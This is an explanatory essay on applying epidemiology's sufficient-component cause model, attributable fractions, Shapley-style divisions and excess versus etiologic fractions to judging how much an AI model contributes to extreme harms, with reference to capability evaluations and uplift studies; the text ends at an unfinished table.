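# Attributing extreme harm to an AI model that supplies only some of its causes

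## What does it mean to supply one cause among several?

Causal attribution means saying what part a factor played in causing an outcome. Epidemiologists do it when they ask how much lung cancer smoking causes, and courts do it when they ask whose carelessness led to an injury. People who test AI models face the same task. These models are trained programs, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that answer questions, write code and use other software to carry out longer jobs. The testers worry most about extreme outcomes, such as a mass-casualty attack that someone prepares with a model's help.

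A model rarely causes extreme harm alone. Even if it is good at planning, someone must still want to do harm, and people, materials, skills and other tools must complete the remaining steps, many of them in places where no model is present. The evaluator observes the model's part and must then tell others how much it matters. The evaluator can easily overstate that part by treating a model that completes the first step as though it had completed the whole pathway, or understate it by dismissing the model because it needs so much help. By the second standard, cigarettes would not count as a cause of lung cancer, since many smokers never get it.

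### The light switch

Epidemiologists have a standard model for causes that produce an effect only in combination with others. Kenneth Rothman introduced it in 1976 as the sufficient-component cause model, and textbooks usually draw it as a set of pies in which each slice is a cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains the idea with a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the power lines are up, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. The switch looks like the only cause because these other conditions are already in place when someone flips it.

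A newly released AI model is in much the same position. The people, laboratories and materials were there the year before, and the model gets the attention because it is what changed.

In this model of causation, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of factors that together inevitably produce the outcome. "Minimal" means that if any one factor is removed, the rest no longer produce the outcome. Each factor in the set is a component cause. The other factors, which must be present before it has any effect, are its causal complement. The switch's causal complement is the power, the wiring and the bulb. A necessary cause is a factor that appears in every sufficient cause of the outcome, so the outcome never occurs without it.

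Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, describe a disease with two causes that are both necessary but not sufficient alone. Phenylketonuria, a disorder that leads to intellectual disability, requires both certain gene variants and a diet high in phenylalanine, a constituent of ordinary protein. Almost everyone eats such a diet and few people carry the genes, so the disease appears purely genetic. Yet doctors prevent it by changing the diet. The cause that explains who gets the disease need not be the one worth acting on. Similarly, if an evaluator found that skill separates the people who succeed at a task from those who fail, that would not settle whether restricting the model is a good way to stop people from succeeding.

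The philosopher J. L. Mackie arrived at a very similar notion in the 1960s, the INUS condition, which is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a larger condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. His example was a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit could not have done this without flammable material nearby, and lightning or an arsonist could have burned the house down instead.

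The component causes in one mechanism do not have to act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland imagine a person whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance and who, many years later, slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are both component causes of the fracture, despite the years between them. So a model that helps someone in the first week of a long project can be a component cause of what happens at the end, even if nobody uses the model again.

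### A harm with three sufficient causes

Let A stand for access to an AI model, and let B, C, D, E and F stand for other factors, of whatever kind, that some harm might require. Suppose that the harm has exactly three sufficient causes: A+B+C, A+D and E+F. Writing ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

harm = (A ∧ B ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ D) ∨ (E ∧ F)

*Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) gives the idea this form in mathematical statistics. It calls a list of sufficient causes determinative when the outcome occurs if and only if at least one cause on the list is complete. The formula therefore relies on the strong assumption that no fourth route is missing from the list.

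What the model does in any one case depends on what else is there:

| Other factors in place | With the model (A) | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | harm | no harm |
| D | harm | no harm |
| E and F | harm | harm |
| B only | no harm | no harm |

The model (A) is not sufficient, because someone who has only A and B cannot cause the harm. Nor is it necessary, because E and F produce the harm without it. But where B and C are present, or where D is, removing the model prevents the harm. Rothman and Greenland point out that, in disease, blocking a cause that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still prevent a substantial amount of illness, because that cause was necessary for some of the cases. This is true even if the other components have not all been identified.

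The table shows that a model can be a cause of a particular harm even if people could bring about that type of harm without it, contrary to a common argument. The E+F route doesn't require the model, but it isn't available to someone who has B and C and lacks E and F. The table also shows that removing the model would not guarantee safety, because the E+F cases would remain.

*Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) sets out epidemiologists' names for the rows. In a "causal" case, the outcome occurs if and only if the exposure is present, as in the first two rows. In a "doomed" case, the outcome occurs with or without the exposure, and in an "immune" case it doesn't occur either way. In a "preventive" case, the outcome occurs only if the exposure is absent. The three sufficient causes above can't produce a preventive row, because none of them includes the absence of A. With a real model, such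 a row might arise, because a person who would have succeeded alone could follow the model's bad advice and fail.

When A, B and C together complete a mechanism, they are equally necessary, because removing any one stops the mechanism. But how much harm is prevented by removing A across a whole population depends on how common B, C and D are. The percentages of harm that people attribute to A, B and C can overlap, so they need not add up to 100.

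### An analogy, with some close relatives

No published work appears to apply Rothman's model to harms from AI. Putting an AI model in the place of A is an argument by analogy. *The causal pie model* has already extended Rothman's model from epidemiology to evolutionary biology and ecology, and several recent works on AI develop similar ideas from different starting points.

The nearest parallel is the NESS test in law, under which conduct is a cause of an injury if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions for it. This is very nearly Rothman's component cause. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system for finding out which machine, program or supervisor caused an accident among robots that take commands from AI. The system records every command in a tamper-evident log. After an accident, it works out which commands the outcome depended on, then re-runs the episode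 with each suspected cause removed to check that the risk falls. Du and Chen prove that, for the kinds of accident they study, their method agrees with an analysis by minimal sufficient sets. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) applies the same family of causal conditions to a moral question. The method in *Audita* needs a record of what the components did and an episode that can be run again. An evaluator thinking about a catastrophe that has not happened has neither, and so can use the same causal logic but not the procedure.

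Epidemiologists have also begun to study AI. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) treat it as something populations are exposed to, somewhat like air pollution, with possible effects on depression or on how people seek care. AI may be the exposure under study, a link between another cause and its effect, or an effect modifier, which makes another cause stronger or weaker. Calling AI an effect modifier is close to saying that it and the other cause belong to one mechanism. But Parikh and colleagues do not use sufficient causes, and they describe the modifier role as a hypothesis that does not yet have direct evidence.

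Psychiatrists have described something like component causes without using the term. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* presents delusions among chatbot users as an interaction of person, platform and context, with no single cause. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on one patient, the clinicians list the chatbot among several interacting factors but say they did not consider it the primary cause. Rothman's model does not rank the causes within a completed mechanism, so none is "primary". If the patient would have deteriorated just as far and as fast without the chatbot, it was not a cause in Rothman and Greenland's sense; otherwise, it was as fully a cause as the drug.

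People intuitively give some components of a system a larger causal role than others, and their ranking can depend on how the system is divided. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged who or what had caused a harm involving AI. When the researchers split the AI system into a language model and a tool that acted on its output, participants gave the tool the larger causal role. An evaluator who tests only the language model is therefore assessing the part that people, on this evidence, tend to see as less of a cause.

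### What evaluators can observe

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, typically by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring the output. For example, Google had specialists judge whether an early Gemini model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Such a test examines only the slice marked A in the diagram. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, defines dangerous capability as a potential which "does not measure realized harm", because harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filter on its output. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a completed task reveals little about how reliably a system would succeed or whether its deployment would permit the feared consequences.

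Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an uplift study as a systematic comparison of people's performance on a task with access to a model and their performance under a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI. In the strongest version, researchers assign participants to the two groups at random so that the groups do not differ systematically in skill or motivation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses of "uplift". Some organisations mean any gain in human performance from AI, while others mean only help to people with bad intentions. OpenAI has also used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

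Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend running both kinds of test on the same task, with three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The gap between people alone and people with the AI is the uplift. The AI-alone condition shows whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed along a finished answer. If the AI performs just as well alone, the user's skill was not one of its complements for that task.

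Even a perfect uplift study does not measure the harm itself. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they set a safe proxy task that resembles part of one. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check that performance on the proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They suggest as a minimum that it explain a quarter of the variation (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25), which is a low bar, since three quarters may remain unexplained. Nobody can test how well the proxy predicts performance in a real attack. The study also combines A only with the complements that the researchers supply, which are willing participants, a workplace and a defined task. The argument has to assume the other complements, including malicious intent.

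### Risk difference and risk ratio

Two measures express what a comparison of this kind finds. The risk difference is the risk with the factor minus the risk without it. The risk ratio is the first divided by the second. In Suzuki's hypothetical study of an unnamed exposure, the outcome occurs in 39% of exposed people and 30% of unexposed people:

risk difference = 0.390 − 0.300 = 0.090

risk ratio = 0.390 / 0.300 = 1.3

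If the exposure were access to a model and the outcome were success at a task, this would mean nine more successes per hundred people, a relative increase of 30%.

The risk ratio and the risk difference can leave very different impressions. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no units and so permits comparison across tasks. But a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, even though the second adds ten times as many successes. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating this as a sign of a new capability that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. It could be, but it could also come from a small study in which one assisted participant succeeded and no unassisted participant happened to. The risk difference stays finite in both situations, and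 an evaluator should want to see it next to the ratio.

Both measures are averages, so they don't show the proportion of each type of case. Suzuki constructed the example so that these proportions are known. The published figures imply that the exposure causes the outcome in 23 of every 100 people in the whole population and prevents it in 14, which leaves a risk difference of nine per hundred. A trial could therefore find a small average effect even if a model helps many people and misleads nearly as many.

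### Where the framework gives out

In Rothman's deterministic model, the outcome follows inevitably once the last component is in place, but real attempts often fail for reasons nobody can name. The usual remedy, which Suzuki describes, is to account for this uncertainty by adding to each sufficient cause one component that stands for everything unspecified. VanderWeele and Robins show that, for any yes-or-no outcome with yes-or-no causes, some set of extra variables will make the scheme work. An evaluator can therefore draw pies for any such outcome, so having drawn them is no evidence that the slices are right.

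A yes-or-no variable fits a model's help poorly because help comes in degrees. Parikh and colleagues point out that developers update their systems between one observation and the next, and that a system which adapts to its user gives each person a somewhat different exposure. "A" is a coarse label for all this. Rothman and Greenland also define a cause with the other conditions held fixed, which is reasonable for wiring, but people who lose one tool may look for another, so the conditions behind the other letters may change too.

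The components of a sufficient cause may also be unknown. Rothman and Greenland write that for biological effects, most and sometimes all of them are. Epidemiologists can work despite this because they have cases to count. They can see lung cancer fall as smoking falls without knowing what made particular smokers susceptible. A catastrophe that has never occurred has no cases to count, so the list of sufficient causes comes from experts imagining how it might happen.

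Better data would only partly help. Each person in a study either has the model or does not, so nobody observes what the same person would have done in the other condition. Even knowing both outcomes would not identify the mechanism. In the table above, an attempt with B and C in place and an attempt with D in place both lead to harm if the model is present and to none if it is absent. A trial could establish that A matters without showing whether it works through A+B+C or A+D, so we would still not know which complement to guard.

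For this reason *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* rates the causal-pie model as more important for concepts than for drawing inferences from data. The epidemiologist Charles Poole went further and doubted that we need anything deeper than potential outcomes, the comparison of what would happen to the same people with and without the exposure. Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, defended the model and the simplified examples used with it. Poole seems right about estimation, because the risk difference and the risk ratio both come from comparing outcomes, and neither requires the causal-pie model. But a comparison of outcomes does not list what the experimenters supplied to both groups. In an uplift study, those things are complements of the AI model, and someone planning real harm would have to find them elsewhere.

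## What percentage of a harm belongs to one component?

Someone who learns that a factor raises the risk of a harm may go on to ask what percentage of the harm is due to it. Epidemiologists have calculated percentages of this kind since the early 1950s. They call them attributable fractions, meaning the share of cases that they ascribe to a factor. Among people who have the factor, the usual formula is

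attributable fraction = (R1 − R0) / R1 = (RR − 1) / RR

Here R1 is the risk with the factor, R0 is the risk the same people would have without it, and RR is the risk ratio, R1/R0. A factor that doubles the risk accounts for half of the cases among people who have it, and one that quadruples the risk accounts for three quarters. The formula counts only cases that would not have occurred without the factor, so it leaves out any that the factor caused to happen sooner.

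Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, calculates the share for a whole population by multiplying this fraction by the proportion of cases that had the factor. If the risk ratio is 3 and 30% of cases had the factor, the share is 0.3 × 2/3, or 20%. (Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, uses the same numbers but gives the answer as 80%.) Because the result depends on how common the factor is, a share calculated for one population doesn't apply to another. A model's share of a harm could rise just because more people gained access to it, with no change in what it can do.

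### More than the whole

Rothman and Greenland illustrate the trouble with these shares using invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Don't drink alcohol | Drink alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smoke | 4 | 12 |

Suppose the differences are entirely causal. If the people who both smoke and drink had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had smoked but not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%, yet removing both causes would prevent only 11 of the 12 cases, because one would occur even if these people did neither.

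In the simplest breakdown that fits these rates, 1 case needs neither exposure, 3 need smoking but not alcohol, 2 need alcohol but not smoking, and 6 need both. Those 6 belong in both smoking's total and alcohol's, because removing either exposure would prevent them.

Benichou cites a proof that the separate shares add up to the share of cases that removing both exposures would prevent, if nobody has both exposures or if their effects on risk add. If the rate with both had been 6 instead of 12, smoking would account for 3 of the 6 cases, alcohol for 2, and removing both would prevent 5. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, give an example meant to show that shares can fail to add up even when nobody has both exposures. Their separate shares are 17% and 38%, and the joint share is 44%. But they calculate each separate share as though the other exposure caused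 no cases. Dividing the cases due to each exposure by the actual total gives 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%.

When causes combine, though, the total of their percentages has no upper limit. Suppose again that a harm's sufficient causes are A+B+C, A+D and E+F, where A is the model. Of ten cases, four occur through A+B+C, three through A+D and three through E+F, with only one route complete in each case. Then A accounts for 70% of the cases, B and C for 40% each, and D, E and F for 30% each, a total of 240%. If an analyst noticed that C was two separate necessary components, the total would rise to 280% without any change in the harm.

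A component that appears in every sufficient cause of a harm has a 100% share of it, and several components can each have that share. Phenylketonuria requires both certain genes and a certain diet, so each accounts for 100% of it.

### "People did most of the work"

The shares of a harm attributable to each of its causes can add up to more than 100%, so subtracting the known shares from 100% does not show how much other causes can account for. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that far less than 40% remained after counting smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes. The estimate may have been too high, but Rothman and Greenland reject this argument against it because the same cancer can have both an occupational cause and a dietary one. Benichou gives a similar example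 from breast cancer. Researchers estimated that four established risk factors accounted for 41% of cases, but a newly discovered factor could still account for more than the remaining 59% by itself.

Counting steps or hours does not show a model's causal share of a harm, which can be large even when people did most of the work. Suppose that people complete nine steps of a ten-step project and the model completes step 1, which they could not have done any other way. The model did a tenth of the work, but every such project would have failed without it, so its attributable fraction is 100%. The people's attributable fraction is also 100%. Similarly, a report that an AI did most of an attack's work does not establish a large causal share, because the attackers might have managed without it.

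The share of variation that a component explains is also a poor substitute for its share of the harm. In 2015 Tomasetti and Vogelstein reported in *Science* that the number of stem cell divisions in a tissue explained about 65% of the variation in cancer risk between tissues. They concluded that only a third of that variation was due to environment or inheritance, and the press took this to mean that two thirds of cancer was bad luck. Krieger recounts a reply by Weinberg and Zaykin, who imagined a new carcinogen that doubles the rate of every cancer. Half of all cases would be due to the carcinogen, but the correlation with cell division would not change, so cell division would still "explain" two thirds of the variation. Likewise, an AI model that everyone in a group uses explains none of the differences in their success, however much it raised everyone's chances.

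A component's share also grows as the component is defined more broadly. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that one could treat being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer and report an attributable fraction of 100% without learning anything about what causes the disease. Similarly, "AI of any kind" will usually have a larger share of a harm than one company's model, and "computers" will usually have a larger share than AI.

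### Making the shares add up

Many researchers find a total above 100% unacceptable. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, write that such a total clearly "makes no sense". Several methods adjust the shares so that they total no more than 100%.

As Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* explains, Eide and Gefeller proposed in 1995 to remove the factors one at a time and credit each with the cases that its removal prevents at that point. These are sequential attributable fractions. For the people who both smoke and drink, removing smoking first takes the rate from 12 to 3, and removing alcohol then takes it from 3 to 1. In the opposite order, the rate goes from 12 to 4 and then to 1. Eide and Gefeller's average attributable fraction is the mean over all possible orders:

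| Order of removal | Credited to smoking | Credited to alcohol | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, then alcohol | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Alcohol, then smoking | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Smoking now gets 6 of the 12 cases, or 50%, and alcohol gets 5, or 42%. Whatever the order, the two shares add up to the 11 cases that removing both would prevent.

The averaging comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a payoff among cooperating players. *A Game‐Theoretic Approach to Partitioning Attributable Risks in Epidemiology* introduced it to the study of disease. The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total; players who contribute identically get the same share; a player who never changes the result gets nothing; and when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate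 games. These conditions are reasonable for dividing winnings fairly, but none of them concerns how smoking and alcohol cause cancer.

In real data, the share assigned to each cause can depend greatly on the order in which the causes are removed. Benichou works through a French study of oesophageal cancer with 200 patients and 775 controls. Drinking at least 40 grams of alcohol a day accounted for 70.9% of cases, smoking at least 10 grams of tobacco a day for 32.4%, and the two jointly for 86.2%. If a health programme eliminated the drinking first, eliminating the smoking afterwards would prevent only another 15.3% of the original cases. If it eliminated the smoking first, eliminating the drinking would still prevent another 53.8%. Averaging each cause's share over the two orders gives 62.4% for alcohol and 23.9% for smoking.

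Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000. They also address a harder problem, that removing one factor can change another. A better diet lowers blood pressure, so a later campaign against high blood pressure has less left to prevent. Ferguson and colleagues simulate these effects for ten risk factors for stroke, using an assumed diagram of which factors influence which. Anyone who did the same for an AI model would need a diagram of what people turn to when they lose access to the model, and would have to guess at much of it.

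Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) apply the Shapley value to AI in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulate economies, financial markets and social networks in which language models act as the participants. When an extreme event occurs, such as a surge in market volatility, they divide its risk among all the actions that led up to it. They re-run the simulation many times, keeping some actions and replacing the rest with actions that experts have marked as safe. The actions' shares add up exactly to the total risk, but each share depends on the alternative the experts chose. If they had chosen a slightly risky alternative to an action, that action would have looked less harmful.

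Causal-pie weights give joint action a share of its own. *Weighing the Causal Pies in Case-Control Studies* (2010) assigns one weight to each class of sufficient cause, assuming that no exposure ever prevents the disease and that joint effects are at least as large as the sum of the separate ones. For the 12 cases above, the weights would be 1/12 for the background, 3/12 for smoking without alcohol, 2/12 for alcohol without smoking, and 6/12 for the two together. These weights are more informative than a single figure for smoking because they show the overlap, but they don't determine how much of the 6/12 belongs to smoking. To get a figure for one exposure when discussing legal liability, Chen and Lee assign it half of the joint pathway.

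Splitting the 6 joint cases equally adds 3 to each factor, which brings smoking to 6 and alcohol to 5, the same as the Shapley division. Price and MacNicoll (2015), in *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, found that the game-theory method always gives the same result as splitting interactions equally, so the real problem is choosing the weights. They also discuss weights proportional to the risks of the individual factors. If the 6 joint cases were split 3 to 2, in proportion to the cases each factor adds alone, smoking would get 6.6 cases and alcohol 4.4.

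How far can the choice of weights move the answer? Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, tried four rules on one set of lung cancer data. The risk was 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. By the ordinary formula, smoking would account for 85% of cases among people with both exposures and asbestos for 79%. Luo and colleagues' rules bring the total down to 100% in quite different ways:

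| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active causes share equally | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| Part reserved for the patient's own vulnerability | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Weighted towards smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| Weighted towards the workplace | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

Some entries are ranges because the four risks only narrow the share of cancers that needed both exposures to between 67% and 79%. That uncertainty changes the result by about one percentage point, while the choice of rule changes smoking's share by almost 30. The workplace rule assigns asbestos a fifth of the responsibility even for a cancer that needed only smoking, because the employer created a hazardous environment. That is a judgement about blame, and more cancer data would not show whether it is right. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to the legal or practical setting. Columbia Public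 Health notes that one comparison found the averaging method's results the most plausible, but that no empirical method exists for choosing between approaches.

### Whether to divide at all

Krieger thinks public health should stop trying to make causes add up to 100%. The best example in Krieger's article is a 1981 report on the causes of cancer that Richard Doll and Richard Peto wrote for the US government. They knew that causes interact and warned against a neat balance sheet of preventable cancers, but the best estimates in their table added up to 97%. In 1985 Peto published almost the same figures but gave the total as "200 or more", with a note that the figures listed added up to about 100 only by coincidence.

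Krieger also criticises the County Health Rankings, which assign 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. When researchers tried to validate these weights, the four factors explained only 54% of the variation in health between counties on average, and just 2.7% in Arizona. Krieger is right to object to forcing the contributions of several causes to total 100%, but overstates the mathematics a little in writing that they "must exceed 100%". They can, but they needn't if the causes rarely act together.

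Those who defend dividing a harm among its causes reply that some decisions require it. Price and MacNicoll give public health management, government compensation schemes and litigation as examples. Even Erren and Morfeld, who doubt that anyone should yet calculate attributable fractions for shift work and cancer, accept average fractions as a solution to the problem of shared responsibility.

The reply is stronger for liability than for budgets. If two defendants must pay for one injury, their payments have to add up to the damages, so a convention for dividing the damages is useful even if it reflects no natural division. Courts do not always divide them, however. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, in which exposure to asbestos at work had raised a claimant's risk of mesothelioma by about 18%. The formula above gives an attributable fraction of about 15%. The UK Supreme Court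 held the occupational exposure fully responsible because it had materially increased the risk.

Someone setting a budget, by contrast, wants to know what the money will prevent. Suppose a programme stops the people in the head and neck table from drinking. If they go on smoking, it prevents 8 of the 12 cases. If another programme has already stopped them smoking, it prevents 2. The average share of 5 doesn't match either result; it is the number one would expect to prevent if a coin toss decided which programme came first. A sequential fraction is more useful here, provided that it uses the order in which the programmes will actually happen. Similarly, the benefit of restricting an AI model depends on which other safeguards will already be in place.

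The effect of removing a factor also depends on how it is removed. Levine observes that persuading people to eat less and giving them liposuction might both reduce obesity, but would have very different effects on deaths. Krieger instead proposes estimating the effect of a specific change, and the article cites a study which found that a $15 minimum wage could have prevented between 2,800 and 5,500 premature deaths in New York City. Such estimates for different changes don't have to add up to any particular total.

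"Smoking gets 6 of the 12 cases" means that someone has divided the cases by a rule that treats the two exposures alike. It does not mean that smoking is to blame for the cases of six identifiable people and not for the rest. If everyone in the group stopped smoking, nine cases would disappear, not six.

An evaluator of an AI model would also struggle to calculate such a division, because it requires the rates with neither factor, with each alone and with both. A study that gives only one of two groups a model, and gives both groups everything else they need, yields only two of these four rates. It can show how much removing the model changes the result when the other components are present, but not what would happen if one of those were missing instead.

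## Does it count if the harm would have happened anyway?

Epidemiologists usually calculate the attributable fraction by counting only cases that would not have occurred without the factor. Someone defending an AI model could use the same reasoning to argue that the model made no difference to an attack if the attackers would eventually have succeeded without it. But that argument applies equally whether they would have needed another week or another twenty years.

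Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, traced much of the confusion over these fractions to timing. They imagine a group of former military personnel who were near a nuclear weapons test, and ask what share of the group's later leukaemia is attributable to the radiation. If researchers follow the group for a set period, the cases are of three types:

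| Type | What the exposure did | Without it, would the person have fallen ill by the end of follow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Yes, at the same time |
| 1 | Brought the illness forward | Yes, but later |
| 2 | Caused an illness that would otherwise have come after follow-up ended, or never | No |

Write A0, A1 and A2 for the number of cases of each type. In a study where everyone had the exposure,

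excess fraction = A2 / (A0 + A1 + A2)

etiologic fraction = (A1 + A2) / (A0 + A1 + A2)

The two fractions differ only in whether they count type 1 cases, the people whom the exposure made ill sooner. If the exposure never prevents the disease, the excess fraction can't be larger than the etiologic fraction, and they are equal when there are no type 1 cases. Textbooks of the time mixed them up. Greenland and Robins quote two definitions that appear within a page of each other in Rothman's 1986 textbook, one that fits the etiologic fraction and one that fits the excess fraction.

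### A quarter of the cases, or all of them

Suppose that 24 of the group develop leukaemia within 20 years of the test, none in the first five years and six in the last five. Suppose also that a perfect comparison group shows that 18 cases would have occurred without the radiation. The excess is then six cases, and the excess fraction is 6/24, or 0.25.

Greenland and Robins give two accounts of what the radiation might have done. In one, everyone who was going to get leukaemia got it five years sooner because of the radiation. Without the radiation, the six people who fell ill in the last five years would still have been well at the end of follow-up, and the other 18 would have fallen ill by then anyway. The radiation harmed all 24, so the etiologic fraction is 1.0. In the other, the radiation caused mutations that led to leukaemia in six people and had no effect on the other 18, so the etiologic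 fraction is 0.25, the same as the excess fraction.

The same data fit both accounts. The comparison group shows how many cases to expect without radiation, but not whether the radiation made those 18 cases occur earlier. A larger study would not show this either. We could tell the two accounts apart only by making strong assumptions about the biology.

Under the ageing account, the excess fraction also depends on when the researchers stop counting. Nobody in the group fell ill in the first five years, so without the radiation nobody would have fallen ill in the first ten. Any case in those ten years was therefore an excess case, and a study of the same people and the same radiation that stopped at year ten would have put the excess fraction at 100%.

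With a long enough follow-up, the excess fraction for death falls to zero whatever the cause. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. The disease killed all of them, so its etiologic fraction is 100%, but 120 years after infection they would all have been dead anyway. The etiologic fraction, however, doesn't reflect how much life was lost. In another of their examples, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in the same trench. The bullet caused the death, so the etiologic fraction is the same whether the soldier would have died from the shell ten seconds later or survived it and lived another 70 years.

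### When a second mechanism is waiting

If the shell would have killed the soldier anyway, the bullet is a redundant cause, because removing it would have left another sufficient cause about to be completed and so would not have prevented the death. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) uses "redundancy" for all cases where a person completes more than one sufficient cause during follow-up. In pre-emption, one sufficient cause is completed before the other, as with the bullet and the shell. In overdetermination, both are completed at the same moment, usually because the last component to arrive belongs to both.

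Overdetermination makes it hard to define a cause. Suppose someone can get the necessary knowledge from either an AI model or an expert adviser, and lacks only one other component, which both routes require. Once they get that component, both routes are complete. Gatto and Campbell follow Rothman in calling something a cause if the outcome would not have occurred when it did without it. By that test, neither the model nor the adviser is a cause, because removing either one alone would not delay the outcome. The NESS test would count both, because each is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

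Redundancy is more common when the components are common and when the mechanisms share some of them. Suppose one mechanism needs the exposure and component A, a second needs components B and C, and 40% of exposed people have each component, independently of the others. Then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of exposed people complete both mechanisms. If the second mechanism needs A and B instead, 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, complete both. Different routes to a deliberate attack share at least one component, because all of them need somebody who intends it. A calculation that treated the routes as independent would probably understate the redundancy.

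Redundancy makes studies understate a factor's causal role. Gatto and Campbell invent a study of liver cancer that compares 100 people who have a certain gene variant with 100 otherwise identical people who lack it. After 12 years, five people in the first group and three in the second have cancer, a risk ratio of 1.7. The variant played a part in three of the five cancers, but one of those three people would have developed cancer four years later without it, through a mechanism involving alcohol and hepatitis C. If the researchers could compare each person with their counterpart at the moment the cancer began, they would count five cases against two, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio of 1.7 gives an excess fraction of 40%, and the ratio of 2.5 gives an etiologic fraction of 60%. If one more of the three cancers had been redundant, the observed ratio would have fallen to 1.25, even though the variant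 would still have played a part in three cancers.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with four people: two who are exposed and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during follow-up, and that person's twin dies later, but before follow-up ends. The other pair survives. Each group has one death, so the risk ratio is 1 and the exposure looks harmless, although it caused the only death among the exposed. Randomisation can't solve this problem, because the groups in the example already match perfectly.

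### Two dates or two pies

In *How many are affected?* (2010), Poole responded to this example by doubting that epidemiologists need anything deeper than potential outcomes. The person with the redundant cancer developed it at the end of year 4 and would otherwise have developed it at the end of year 8. Her risk was therefore higher over six years but unchanged over two years or 12. To Poole, the two dates already explain this result, and the word "redundancy" hides the fact that the investigator chose the 12 years arbitrarily.

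Gatto and colleagues replied that potential outcomes show the difference between the two effects but not what determines its size. The component model shows that some redundancy is inevitable when a disease has several sufficient causes, and that redundancy grows as the components of those causes become more common or overlap. Suzuki describes potential outcomes as a way to ask "what if?" and the component model as a way to ask "why does it happen?"

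An evaluator of an AI model doesn't have Poole's two dates, because nobody can observe when an attack would have happened without the model. To judge whether another route was close to completion, the evaluator has to ask what that route required and how many people had what was required. The component model helps with this.

Poole also found a contradiction in the example. A sufficient cause is supposed to produce its outcome inevitably, yet this person completes a second sufficient cause in year 8 and doesn't get a second cancer. She should have had the disease twice if it could recur, as heart attacks do, and if it couldn't, the second set of causes was never complete. Gatto and colleagues defended their simplifications in general, arguing that an unrealistic assumption does no harm if the argument holds without it.

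The objection matters more for attacks than for liver cancer, because attacks can recur. Suppose one group uses a model to attack a company this year, and a different group would have attacked the same company next year anyway. The company may suffer both attacks, in which case the first is an additional harm. "It would have happened anyway" is a good defence only if the later harm would have been the same one and the earlier harm replaced it.

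### How long the study lasts

Uplift studies usually count how many people have finished a task by a fixed date. They therefore estimate something like the excess fraction over the length of the study, but for a proxy task rather than the harm itself.

Greenland and Robins have an example in which an exposure halves everyone's lifetime, and the same mathematics works for a model that halves the time everyone takes to finish a project. Suppose that nobody gives up, that people without the model take ten weeks on average, and that their finishing times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of finishing in the next week is the same however long someone has been working. By week t, a proportion 1 − e^(−t/10) have finished without the model and 1 − e^(−t/5) with it. Applying their formula to studies of different lengths gives:

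| Length of study | Finished with the model | Finished without it | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
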